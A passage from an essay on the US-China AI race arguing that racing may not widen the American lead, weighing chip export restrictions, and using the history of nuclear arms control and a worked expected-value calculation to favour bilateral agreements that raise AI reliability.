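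Moving faster may not widen the American lead. If Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, each American advance helps them too, and a faster race could leave China the same number of months behind, with less time for safety on both sides. Restricting chip exports, by contrast, slows China without directly making American companies less careful, so someone who prefers an American lead could support the restrictions and oppose racing. But the restrictions help with safety only if American companies use the extra months for it, and they may increase China's fear of what the US intends to do with its lead.

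Agreements between the two countries could protect more of what each values. Drexel dismisses many proposals for cooperation as naive but points to the history of nuclear weapons. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. The US and the Soviet Union later helped build inspection systems and limit the spread of the weapons, although each still wanted the other to fail. For someone who uses the forecast scores of 61 and 43 and gives the US an 85% chance of winning the race, an agreement that raised the reliability of AI from 0.6 to 0.9 in both countries would be worth 17.5 points. Making an American victory certain, with reliability still at 0.6, would be worth 1.6 points.
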